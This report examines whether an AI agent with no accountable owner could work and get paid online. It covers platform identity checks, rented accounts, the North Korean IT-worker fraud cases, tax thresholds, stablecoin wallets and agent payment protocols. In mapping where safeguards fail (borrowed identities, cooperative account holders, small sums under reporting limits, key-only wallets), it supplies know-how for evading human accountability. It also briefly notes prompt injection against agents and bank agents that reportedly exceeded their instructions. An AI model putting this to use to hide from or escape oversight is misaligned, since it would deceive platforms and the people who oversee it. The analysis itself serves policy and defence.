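People opened the accounts that the OpenLife agents used, so that trial didn't test whether an agent could get one by itself. On most labor platforms, the main obstacle is identity verification, which means checking that an account belongs to a real, named person. An AI system has no passport or face to scan, so to work on these sites, an ownerless agent would have to fake an identity or use a real person's, with or without that person's help.

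### What the platforms require now

The table below compares the rules in Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide*, Upwork's help pages, Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer*, Mercor's *ID Verification* and Handshake AI's *Identity verification and account authenticity*. Mercor and Handshake AI recruit people for AI training work. The last row gives MTurk's rules from shortly before it closed.

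| Platform | First checks | Repeat checks | AI and automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Photo ID, face scan, mobile number | Face scans at intervals and after suspicious activity | No AI tools unless the study asks for them |
| Upwork | Photo ID; sometimes a selfie or video call, phone code or proof of location | At intervals, or when Upwork sees a risk | No unapproved automation; agents may use an official connection |
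| Fiverr | Phone number, business details, photo ID and selfie | When Fiverr has safety concerns or regulations require it | AI may support a freelancer's skill but not replace it |
| Mercor | Photo ID and selfie video | Usually with each new offer | No LLM-written answers |
| Handshake AI | Identity; sometimes qualifications and location | At intervals, on request | Only the verified account holder may do the work |
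| MTurk (closed) | Tax details and an automated identity check | Not stated | No robots in place of human judgment |

Amazon Mechanical Turk's identity check usually took a few minutes, and a failure was final. The site also held back new workers' earnings for at least ten days and limited how many tasks anyone could do in a day, partly to deter robots. Judging by Xu and Malkin's survey, these rules did not keep out machine-written answers.

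At least one employer, Mercor, has become stricter. An earlier version of its guide, *Complete ID Verification*, stated that workers would usually verify their identity only once. Handshake AI's rules are less clear. Its policy allows periodic checks, but its *Identity Verification* describes the check as a one-time requirement.

Fiverr lets people open an account without verifying their identity, but it may keep a new freelancer's services out of its catalog until they do. In *Verify your identity*, Fiverr warns clients that its checks rely on information provided by freelancers, so it "cannot guarantee that they are who they claim to be".

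The rules on AI mostly depend on what clients are paying for. Prolific's *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* forbids chatbots by default. Fiverr permits AI in every category of work, and freelancers don't have to list the tools they use. But they must respect a client's request for work without AI, and they may not deliver raw AI output as their own effort. Fiverr considers these points when someone complains about an order. An agent doing all the work on a Fiverr account would therefore break the rules, but Fiverr would have little reason to investigate if the client was satisfied.

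### What each check proves

A document check shows that an identity document appears genuine and that its details match the account. If the document is stolen, the person it describes may know nothing about the account.

A selfie ties the document to a face. A liveness check adds evidence that the face belongs to someone in front of the camera at that moment, not to a photograph. Mercor, for example, has workers turn their heads from side to side while recording a video. Someone using a stolen passport would find these checks much harder to pass than a document check alone. But the checks last only a few minutes, and workers do none of the paid work during that time.

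Phone and tax details prove less about who is present. A code sent by text message shows that somebody controls a phone number. Tax details identify whose income the state should record, which helps an investigator later but doesn't show who earned it. These checks are more useful when the names must match. Upwork requires the same name on a worker's ID, tax information and withdrawal method, and Prolific requires the same name on the ID and the PayPal account, so an agent can't use one person's ID with another person's payment account.

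Some Mercor applicants also have to pass a recorded video interview, which usually takes about 20 minutes. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, an AI interviewer asks the questions and evaluates the answers. The interview tests whether the applicant knows the subject and creates a recording that Mercor could compare with the ID. But the result carries over to later applications, so the person on the recording may have had no part in work submitted months later.

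Repeat checks are the best defense against an account changing hands. Prolific asks some participants for a face scan after they submit a study. According to Prolific's *Why have I been asked to recheck my identity?*, they have one hour to begin the scan and another hour to finish it. Anyone who misses the deadline loses access to new studies until they repeat the phone, ID and onboarding checks.

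Even rare checks add up over a long career. Prolific does not publish how often they happen, but suppose that one submission in 500 triggers a face scan at random. The workers whose records Sehgal and colleagues examined had each made about 1,750 submissions. The chance of making that many without a single scan is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{1750} \approx 3\%$$

An agent with nobody to sit in front of the camera would probably lose the account long before then. But the scans may achieve very little if the account's real owner is willing to help, because the owner could pass every scan honestly and leave all the surveys to an agent. Prolific tells researchers that the scans confirm that "the account owner is the person completing submissions", but they only confirm that the owner is available when Prolific asks for a scan.

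Platforms also differ in what they do with a worker's money after a failed check. If a face scan doesn't match, Prolific may close off the account for good, but it still lets the participant cash out the existing balance. This protects honest people whose scans fail because of poor lighting, but it also means some impostors get paid. Upwork blocks withdrawals until the worker completes verification, and in serious cases it may return the money to clients. This deters impostors more, but an honest freelancer also loses more if Upwork makes a mistake.

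### Shared, rented and sold accounts

The largest gap in identity verification is that a real person can open an account that someone or something else then uses. The document is genuine, the face matches it and the tax details are correct, so the account passes, but these checks don't show who is doing the work.

The platforms all know that people share and sell accounts. Fiverr's *Community Standards* prohibits offering to buy or sell accounts and using one's own details to open an account for someone else. Upwork bans sharing, selling and transferring accounts, and says it reports possible crimes to the police. According to an old Amazon Mechanical Turk blog post, MTurk first warned users who shared an account and closed the account only if the sharing continued.

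Bans have not eliminated the trade in accounts. Litman's team found Facebook posts selling MTurk accounts, and a website selling freelance accounts to North Korean workers stayed online for years. Prolific claims that its safeguards mean accounts "cannot be shared, rented, or sold", but no platform can guarantee that. Prolific looks for unusual log-ins, devices and submission patterns, and requires a face scan when it finds them. This probably works well when an account is sold to a stranger, because the buyer's devices and habits differ from the seller's. It should work less well when the owner stays involved, for example by letting an agent run on their own computer.

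No published study measures how many accounts on any platform are rented or shared. Platforms count the ones they catch but rarely publish the figures.

Renting an account also complicates the idea of an agent with no accountable owner, because the police could find the person whose name is on the account, and that person might face charges. But the account holder may have no control over the agent, may not know what it does with its earnings, and may believe they are renting to an ordinary freelancer in another country. Punishing them would close one account without stopping the agent. The agent could be hard to notice even though its account leads to a real person, so an investigator should ask what the account holder knows as well as whether the identity is real.

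### Agents inside verified accounts

In August 2026, Upwork made it harder to distinguish a person's account from an agent's by launching a connection that lets clients and freelancers use Upwork through AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. Upwork (2026) said that agents had already been trying to log in on behalf of users who wanted to hire someone. A freelancer's agent can now use the freelancer's verified account to look for suitable jobs, draft proposals, follow messages from clients and submit finished work.

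The safeguards depend on the user's approval. ConductAtlas's (2026) summary of the terms of the July test version describes three levels of permission. An agent could search jobs and view profiles freely. It could prepare proposals and messages, but the user had to confirm them before they were sent. For anything involving contracts or money, the user had to log in to Upwork directly. Messages written by the agent had to be labeled as such, and the user was responsible for everything the agent did.

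This is a sensible design for agents that have owners. It gives honest users a permitted route, so Upwork can treat other automation as more suspicious. Under Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly*, unapproved automation can lead to a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block, even when the tool is harmless.

The official connection could also make a rented account look more normal, because software that finds jobs and writes to clients around the clock is no longer unusual in itself. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* reports that Upwork's own assistant, Uma, already helps workers draft proposals. The confirmation step then becomes the most important evidence of human involvement, but it is only as good as Upwork's grounds for believing that the verified person gave it. Even a confirmation from that person doesn't show careful review,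 since someone could approve forty proposals in a minute.

Upwork's ordinary rules don't guarantee that the verified person does the work, either. A freelancer may subcontract it if the client agrees, so verification only establishes whom the client can hold responsible.

### The North Korean IT workers

The closest human precedent is North Korea's use of remote IT workers. The government has sent thousands of skilled workers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, to get jobs with foreign companies by posing as other people. Individual workers have earned as much as $300,000 a year, and together they bring in hundreds of millions, according to a 2022 advisory by the FBI and the State and Treasury departments, cited in a later US Department of Justice indictment. In 2024 a United Nations panel of experts put the total at $250 million to $600 million a year. The $300,000 must be far above average,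 since 3,000 workers earning that much would bring in $900 million.

The workers needed a lot of help. Companies usually send a new remote employee a laptop, so helpers in the United States received the laptops and kept them running in ordinary homes. The workers operated the laptops from abroad while appearing to be in the United States. Investigators call these homes "laptop farms." Other helpers supplied identities, accounts and ways to move money. Some did not know whom they were working for.

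The case most relevant to labor platforms involves Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold and rented out other people's identities through the website Upworksell.com. The US Department of Justice says that overseas workers used these identities, starting in 2021, to find jobs on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. It does not name the platforms, though the website's name suggests that Upwork was one. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in three states to host computers.

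CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts over six years. These included email, social media and payment accounts as well as accounts on job sites, so the number of freelance accounts was smaller. His customers got work at 40 US companies. Nobody has published how many accounts the platforms rejected, so it is impossible to calculate how often the checks failed. Many of the accounts also date from before the platforms' current rules.

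Didenko set up accounts in the stolen names with US money transmitters, firms that send money for customers without being banks. His customers' earnings went through these accounts to banks abroad. According to Help Net Security's *Man gets five years for aiding North Korean IT employment scam*, much of the income appeared in official records under the names of the Americans whose identities he had stolen, so to the tax authorities it seemed to be theirs. This kept the workers out of the records, but a victim billed for tax on a job they never had would have good reason to complain.

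Didenko agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, including about $181,000 in cash and cryptocurrency that investigators had already seized, according to the US Department of Justice. Supplying identities can therefore be lucrative in itself, and a worker who depends on such a supplier has to share the income.

### What exposed the schemes

Didenko's link to another helper, Christina Chapman, led to the end of his business. CyberScoop reports that in late 2023 a customer asked him to send a computer to a laptop farm she ran in Arizona. By then, according to prosecutors, Chapman's operation had placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. US authorities arrested her in May 2024. Polish police arrested Didenko the same month, and the Justice Department seized his website. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* says that workers who used Didenko's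 services were also working with Chapman.

Chapman received 102 months in prison in 2025, and Didenko received five years in February 2026. In a statement quoted by The Record, the Justice Department said the fraud "would be much more difficult to execute" without people like Didenko.

Investigators have since concentrated on the laptop farms. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states. In September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) also reports two arrests and charges against 14 people.

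The two men arrested allegedly helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. News reports attributed this money to the Texas farms, but *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) notes that the Department did not answer questions about whether the raids and the arrests were connected, so the $3 million is not a reliable estimate of what those 40 homes earned. The total averages about $43,000 per company, which suggests months-long jobs more than small freelance projects.

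The raids may not reduce the fraud for long, because a network with thousands of workers can replace 40 laptop farms. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the workers to recover quickly.

Investigators solved all of these cases, so the sample is biased. Schemes with fewer helpers or more careful ones may have lasted longer without being discovered. Even in this sample, Didenko's business lasted around six years, and investigators exposed the schemes mainly through people and equipment in the physical world. There is little sign that any client noticed a problem with the work itself.

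### How the workers used AI

The North Korean workers also use AI. In January 2025 the FBI warned employers that some were using AI and face-swapping software to hide their identities in video interviews. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers relied on Claude to get and keep jobs at large US companies. Some of them seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it.

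Anthropic's finding is important for judging ownerless agents. If a worker cannot do the job without an AI model, the model is supplying much of the skill, and the person is there to appear on a call, answer a manager's question or arrange for a laptop to arrive at the right house. Models have improved a great deal since then and could probably now do more of the work, but the need for a person at the identity checks has changed much less.

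If investigators find an account that produces AI-written code at all hours under a borrowed name, it could be run by an ownerless agent or by a North Korean worker using a chatbot. The worker is much more likely, because there are thousands of such workers and nobody has confirmed a case of an ownerless agent doing this.

### Could an agent do the same?

The North Korean schemes show that false identities can support paid remote work for years, but not that an agent could arrange this alone. North Korea recruits and trains its workers, finds helpers abroad and has long experience of moving money despite sanctions. If one account fails, the worker can move to another while the government covers their expenses. A lone agent would start with none of this, and a few weeks without income could shut it down.

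An agent would have some advantages, however. It could operate many accounts at once, while a human worker can attend only so many meetings and hold only so many jobs. Copies of an agent also don't need sleep or a salary. Agents don't carry the sanctions risk that makes North Korean workers a national security priority. A company that suspects a worker is North Korean will probably call the FBI, but a client who suspects a freelancer is an AI may just stop hiring them.

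If a platform allows one account per person, an agent with a hundred accounts on it needs a hundred people's identities, and each must pass repeated checks. Those identities would not be cheap for the agent, even if its labor were. More accounts would also give the platform more chances to notice that the same software was running them.

The agent could try to hire helpers through sites such as RentAHuman, which already let software post jobs for people, but each helper would add risk. If an operation has ten helpers, and each independently has a 10% chance of attracting an investigation in a given year, the chance that none does is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. In practice, the helpers' risks are linked, as Didenko discovered when his business became linked to Chapman's, and one arrest can expose a whole group. Helpers could also easily cheat an agent, because it could hardly take them to court.

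Many of the North Korean workers held what looked like ordinary remote jobs, with company laptops, managers and regular pay. An agent would probably take short freelance projects instead, which involve fewer meetings and no shipped equipment. It then wouldn't need a laptop farm, which investigators have found the easiest part of the schemes to raid. But short projects pay less per client, and the agent would have to keep finding new clients.

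The precedent suggests that an agent with committed human help could earn money quietly, and that an agent with no human help is unlikely to. An agent with a single willing account holder falls in between. It could pass most checks on one account, but it would depend completely on that person, who could take the money or change the password at any time.

### Proving that a person is present

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing identity documents with a digital credential that lets people prove to a website that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. Neither the issuer nor the websites could trace a person's activity across sites.

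The main idea is simpler than it sounds. The issuer confirms that someone is a person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by meeting them. The person's phone then stores a secret number, $k$. When the person joins a website $s$, the phone calculates a pseudonym:

$$P = H(k, s)$$

Here $H$ is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that $k$ belongs to a valid credential, without revealing $k$. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account. On another site the pseudonym is completely different, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

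World ID is the best-known attempt to build something like this. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's eyes. Software converts the iris pattern into a code and compares it with existing codes to check whether the person has enrolled before. Once enrolled, the person can prove to a website that they have a World ID without giving a name.

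On a labor platform, iris-based credentials would mainly help by limiting the number of accounts an agent could open. An agent could invent any number of names, but each extra account would need another person's credential, which would make large operations more expensive.

However, a credential would not show who does the work. Its holder could lend it to an agent, just as a Prolific participant could lend an account, and people were reportedly already selling World IDs in 2023. Repeat face scans would make lending less convenient, but a cooperating owner could still complete them for the agent.

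Anonymous credentials also have a drawback specific to ownerless agents, because a credential that hides its holder's name gives the platform nobody to hold responsible. A passport check is better in this respect. A platform could ask for both, but that would remove most of the privacy benefit. It could also let a court order the issuer to reveal a name, but the issuer would then have to keep a link between the name and the credential, which the credential is supposed to prevent. Personhood credentials seem better suited to social media, where limiting fake accounts is often enough, than to sites that have to pay and tax their users.

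### Privacy and exclusion

Biometric checks create a serious privacy problem because a person can replace a stolen password but not a face or an iris. Kenya suspended the activities of World ID's developer in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data in Spain in March 2024. The developer says that the Orb deletes images by default and that the system encrypts the remaining codes. This reduces the potential damage from a leak, but users still have to trust that the device works as described.

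Supporters of personhood credentials also point out that the present system offers little privacy. Upwork's verification provider may keep images of a worker's ID for up to a year and selfies for up to three years. Fiverr deletes both after 30 days but keeps some details, including a scrambled form of the ID number, which presumably helps it recognize a document it has seen before. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews and facial biometrics, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices*. An honest worker who registers with five platforms may have to trust all five, and their suppliers, with images of their face.

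Strict rules also shut out real people. Prolific turns away anyone who has an expired ID, has a phone number from another country, or is temporarily abroad, and it says its support staff can't make exceptions. Fiverr charges some new freelancers a verification fee, and Mercor requires a fairly recent phone. Migrants, refugees and people who have changed their names are probably the most likely to have trouble. Upwork accepts some refugee and asylum documents, so platforms can reduce this harm without giving up identity checks.

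Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single company or government. Someone without a passport could then use an issuer that accepts other evidence. But if a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts. For a labor platform, a limit of five accounts per person would still be a great improvement on no limit.

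Alternatively, a platform could require each agent to carry a credential naming the person or company responsible for it, much as Upwork's connection ties every agent to a verified account. Human workers would then not all have to prove that they are human, and clients would have someone to complain to. But an ownerless agent has nobody to name, so it would have good reason to stay unregistered and present itself as a person. Registration would make honest agents easier to manage, but the platform would still have to find the others through their behavior or payments.

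## Following the payout through banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency

Anyone can complete a survey or translation, but the payment has to go to a bank account, a payment service or a digital wallet. Most of the companies that run these must legally know whose money they handle. An agent without an accountable owner could use a real person's name at every step from the platform to the bank, or look for work that pays in cryptocurrency, where it may not need a name.

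### From the client to the worker

On a freelance marketplace, the client usually pays before the work starts. The money stays in escrow, where neither side can take it until the client accepts the work or somebody settles their dispute. Survey panels and microtask sites are similar, except that the client pays in advance for a whole batch and then approves the submissions.

After approval, the platform often holds the payment for a period and can still cancel it if it finds a problem. It then adds the money to the worker's balance, which is only a record of what the platform owes. The worker can't spend the money elsewhere until the payout.

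| Step | Who has the money | What it needs to know about the worker | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow or approval | Platform or its payment partner | Account details | Usually nothing |
| Holding period and balance | Platform or its payment partner | Name, tax details and often ID | Yearly income, in some cases only above a minimum |
| Payout | Payment firm | Name and destination account | Suspicious payments |
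| Bank account | Bank | Name, date of birth, address and ID number | Suspicious payments |
| Wallet at a cryptocurrency exchange | Exchange | Name and ID | Suspicious payments |
| Wallet controlled by a key | Whoever has the key | Nothing | Nothing, though the payments are often public |
| Spending | Supplier | Billing details, or nothing | Usually nothing |

Payment delays are a bigger problem for an agent than for most people, because an agent that runs out of money stops running. To last through MTurk's ten-day hold on new workers' earnings, an agent spending $15 a day, the allowance in the OpenLife trial, would have needed $150 in reserve, plus whatever it spent while waiting for the client's approval. The hold also gives the platform time to investigate before it releases the money.

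### Names at the bank

US rules require a bank to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and to verify the customer's identity, even for small accounts. Payment services that transmit money, such as PayPal, also have to run anti-money-laundering programs and report suspicious payments. The usual threshold for mandatory reports has been $5,000 at a bank and $2,000 at a money transmitter, though firms can report smaller sums.

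Most payouts for platform work are much smaller than that, and they attract little attention partly because they look ordinary. A bank would need a reason beyond the payment itself to look into a few hundred dollars sent by a well-known marketplace to an account in the same name as the worker's profile.

European Union law also requires banks to identify customers when they open an account, whatever the amount involved. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have required cryptocurrency firms to send the names of the payer and the recipient with transfers of any size between firms.

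Sanctions rules have no minimum amount either. A US company that pays a sanctioned person $5 breaks the law, even if by mistake. Companies therefore compare their customers' names with official lists, such as those of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). This is one reason North Korean workers need other people's names. An AI agent is not on any list, and the person whose name it uses probably isn't either, so screening would stop it only by chance.

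All these rules share the main weakness of labor platforms' identity checks. If a willing helper receives an agent's earnings in their own bank account, every name in the records is correct.

### Tax forms and small sums

Tax reports could expose an agent's income, but in the United States small earners mostly fall below the reporting minimum. According to the IRS (2025), a platform or payment firm that settles payments between clients and workers must file Form 1099-K only when a worker both receives more than $20,000 and has more than 200 transactions. Someone could complete 200 jobs in a year at $200 each, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, and receive $40,000 without triggering the form. Someone who answered 10,000 surveys at $1.25 each would also not trigger it, because the total would be only $12,500.

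A business that pays a worker directly files Form 1099-NEC instead. The minimum for that form was $600 a year until it rose to $2,000 in 2026, as Weissman explains in *Tax Bill Changes 1099 Reporting Thresholds*. Running an agent for a year on OpenLife's allowance would cost $5,475. If the agent earned just that much through a US platform, the platform would not have to file a 1099-K, but a single company that paid it the same amount directly would have to file a 1099-NEC.

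A worker who earns too little to trigger a tax report may still have given the platform a tax number, which an investigator could later trace to a name. Some US states also set lower reporting minimums.

If a worker provides no valid tax number, the payer has to withhold 24% of the payment and send it to the IRS. This backup withholding could easily turn an agent's profit into a loss, but small earners are largely exempt from it too. Groom Law Group notes that the threshold for direct payments rose to $2,000 along with the reporting minimum. For platforms, the IRS has proposed the same limits as for Form 1099-K, $20,000 and 200 transactions.

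The European Union is much stricter. Under DAC7, an EU directive on tax cooperation, platforms have to collect, verify and report details such as a worker's address and tax number, according to *DAC7 for sellers* by Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. People who sell goods are exempt if they make fewer than 30 sales a year for no more than €2,000 in total. People who sell services have no such exemption, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), so a platform would have to report a freelancer who earned €5.

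DAC7 also has limits. Platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr report service workers only if the workers are EU tax residents, according to *DAC7* by the tax software company Fonoa. They would not have to report income that an agent earned through the account of someone outside the EU. The directive also defines a personal service as work by "one or more individuals," according to International Tax Review's *DAC7 adds reporting obligations for EU digital platform operators*. A platform that believes its worker is a person will report the income anyway, but a marketplace that openly sells work by software might argue that the definition doesn't cover that work.

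The Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) tells sellers to check what platforms have reported about them. Someone whose identity an agent had stolen might discover the agent's income this way, but a willing account holder might just pay the tax.

### Hired but not paid

Some job boards accept agents as workers but have no good way to pay them. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an agent that registered with seven boards in one night and received nothing from any of them. On Superteam Earn, an agent can win a bounty (a prize for completing a task), but only a human can claim the money. Another board required a wallet that could sign transactions. The write-up of that night concludes that agents can already complete the work, but getting them paid is still an unsolved problem.

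This is one agent's experience over one night. Several payments were still pending when the write-up appeared, so some may have arrived later. Trends.vc also mentions another agent that did get paid. But there seems to be little money available. The TaskMarket board showed about 32,000 agents online and about $2,400 in payments since its launch, or roughly 7.5 cents per agent.

Patrick McKenzie, who writes about banking and payments, received a similar complaint by email in August 2026. The sender openly claimed to be an AI agent and said it was having trouble getting paid. The claim is unverified, and a person could have written the email as a joke or had a chatbot write it. Agents on job boards have had the same trouble, which makes the complaint believable but also easy to invent.

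### Wallets that need only a key

A cryptocurrency wallet has a public address, which works like an account number, and a secret number called a private key. To send money, the owner's software uses the key to sign an instruction to pay another address. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared record of payments, check that the signature matches the sender's address. They don't check who or what signed the instruction, so any agent that can store a key can hold money.

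Stablecoins make these wallets practical for everyday payments, because a coin tied to the dollar will be worth about the same next week. An agent with a wallet can receive stablecoins at any hour, from any country and in tiny amounts.

An agent can quickly lose earnings held in cryptocurrency. In *SoK* (2026), Mao, Wang and colleagues review the security of agents that handle money. Hidden instructions in text can trick an agent into making an unauthorized trade, and a malicious add-on can drain its wallet. Blockchain payments are irreversible, so an agent that sends its savings to the wrong address can't ask a bank to recall the payment.

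### Payment standards for agents

With x402, the payment protocol behind the millions of small sales that Jin and colleagues counted, payment is part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, started the protocol. It works like this:

1. An agent requests something from a website, such as a piece of data.
2. The website replies with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and with instructions that a program can read.
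3. The agent pays and sends the request again.
4. The website delivers the data.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller or a person to approve the payment. Mao and colleagues list computing among the things agents can buy this way. Some companies that rent out servers also accept cryptocurrency directly. So an agent could earn stablecoins and spend them on the computers and models it runs on, without ever needing ordinary money.

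The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives agents a standard way to describe and negotiate a payment before committing to it, on both blockchains and traditional payment systems. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026. They judged the most mature standard they reviewed to be the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo. It lets an agent set money aside once and draw on it for many small purchases, which would suit an agent that pays for each request to a model.

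A proposed standard called ERC-8183 would provide escrow without a platform. A client puts money into a program on a blockchain, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the program releases the money. The proposal was a response to more than $3 million of unprotected transactions between agents on one platform, though nobody has audited that figure. The evaluator can itself be an AI agent, so the arrangement might need no human. The arrangement would also be an obvious target, because anyone who can fool the evaluator can get paid for bad work.

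These standards solve the technical problem of paying an agent, but they don't give anyone a reason to hire one.

### Earnings that start on ordinary platforms

Most of the money for online work is on platforms such as Prolific and Upwork, which pay people under their verified names. To turn these earnings into stablecoins, somebody has to move them from a named account to an exchange or payment firm that also checks names. The coins can then go to a wallet that opens with only a key.

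An agent that works on these platforms would therefore need a person's name at least until the money reached the exchange. If the person cooperates, the name may be enough, but the agent would rely on their honesty with every payout.

An agent that wanted to be paid without any name attached would have to find clients who pay in cryptocurrency from the start. It might find them on OKX AI, a marketplace that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened in June 2026, where agents hire each other and pay in stablecoins. Ramesh reports in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2026) that people who deploy agents there don't need a standard OKX profile. OKX plans to run its security and anti-fraud checks within the marketplace itself, so it could still monitor users who have no profile. Agents have found little work on similar marketplaces so far.

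### Freezing and tracing

A private key doesn't give complete control over a stablecoin, because the company that issues the coins can usually freeze them. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, can both block an address, which makes their coins there unusable. An exchange can also freeze whatever a customer keeps with it, just as a bank can.

US rules on stablecoins are still incomplete. The GENIUS Act, the main US law on them, takes effect on January 18, 2027, as does a rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, on matters such as the reserves that back the coins. That rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

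In April 2026 OFAC and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another part of the US Treasury, proposed rules on those subjects in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that issuers would count as financial institutions and would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions. The duties would cover coins that have already changed hands as well as those an issuer sells directly, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

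The proposal would have a limited effect on agents, at least for now. It leaves out the requirement to identify customers, which regulators expect to cover in another rule, according to Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements*. It would also take effect 12 months after the final version appears, according to Mondaq. Since the public could comment until June 2026, the new duties can't apply before the middle of 2027.

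To use these powers, an issuer has to know which wallet to freeze, and an agent that earned its coins honestly has no victims to report it.

Tracing is a greater danger to the agent. Many blockchains keep a permanent public record of every payment, so investigators can follow coins from wallet to wallet until they reach a company that knows who its customer is, such as an exchange or a server company with billing records. They could do this a year after the payments, even if nobody suspected the agent at the time. Some cryptocurrencies hide payment details, but the main stablecoins usually run on blockchains that don't.

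Even so, if an agent earns stablecoins from other software and spends them on computing that needs no account, an investigator might trace every payment and still not find a person. The investigator could then ask the stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's wallet or ask the computing supplier to stop serving the agent.

### Agents that spend their users' money

Many agents already spend money lawfully for people who have told them to. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

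OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment system for these agents, on November 13. It was first available to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan, and it works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, a user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, then approves them with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card, and each approval creates a record of what the user allowed.

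This would be little use to an ownerless agent, which has no face to scan and needs to receive money as well as spend it. But OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. If a user then died or lost interest, the agent might keep buying things until it reached a limit or the card expired. Nobody would be in charge of it, but it would be paying with the user's card rather than its own earnings.

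As lawful agents spread, automated purchases will also look less unusual. Payment firms could once treat them as a likely sign of fraud. OpenAI is now working with fraud-detection companies and payment providers so that they stop rejecting its agents' purchases by mistake. This makes sense for customers, but firms will need better evidence than automation to recognize an agent that nobody authorized.

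### Banks and shops that block agents

Some companies want to keep agents out. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, about two weeks after its launch in September 2026. According to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026), Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself as an AI while browsing. Meta replied that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that users approve every transaction. Amazon can't check these approvals because they happen inside Muse. United Airlines has also said it will block agents from booking tickets, according to Constantin.

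JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that it detects logging in to customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called these agents too risky for clients and the bank, as Joshua Hong reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). The bank still lets customers share their data through approved services. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) lists Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi as restricting outside agents too, and describes customers giving agents their passwords.

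It is unclear how much harm these agents have done. Axios reported that some had reached customers' accounts and seemed to have exceeded their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Some banks are more open to AI agents, such as the German bank Scalable Capital, which Hong reports lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

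These blocks would hinder an agent that had borrowed somebody's bank account and needed to use the bank's website. They would do less to stop routine payments, because a payout can arrive and a server company can charge a card each month without anyone logging in.

Several companies are developing ways for agents to identify themselves. Meta and the AI customer service company Sierra are working on a standard called Poppy that would let a business recognize when an agent is acting for a customer. The identity company Proof has introduced x401, which lets a website require proof of whom an agent represents, based on a government ID and a biometric check. Like registration on labor platforms, these standards would do little about an agent that pretends to be a person.

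### What financial regulators want to know

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has published some of the most specific guidance on agents and money. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published in November 2026, sets out what the regulator expects of companies that offer or encounter AI agents. According to the summary in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet an agent controls.

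The question about wallets comes closer to addressing ownerless agents than anything else in this guidance, and the FCA has left firms to answer it. A cautious bank might refuse such payments, but it first has to know that an agent controls the wallet, and the address alone doesn't show that.

Existing British rules are based on the assumption that a person is paying. They require a customer's explicit consent before a payment, and Payment Expert (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to an agent acting on its own in many situations. The rules also require payment firms to check that a request comes from their customer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that this check is impossible if the customer takes no part in the transaction.

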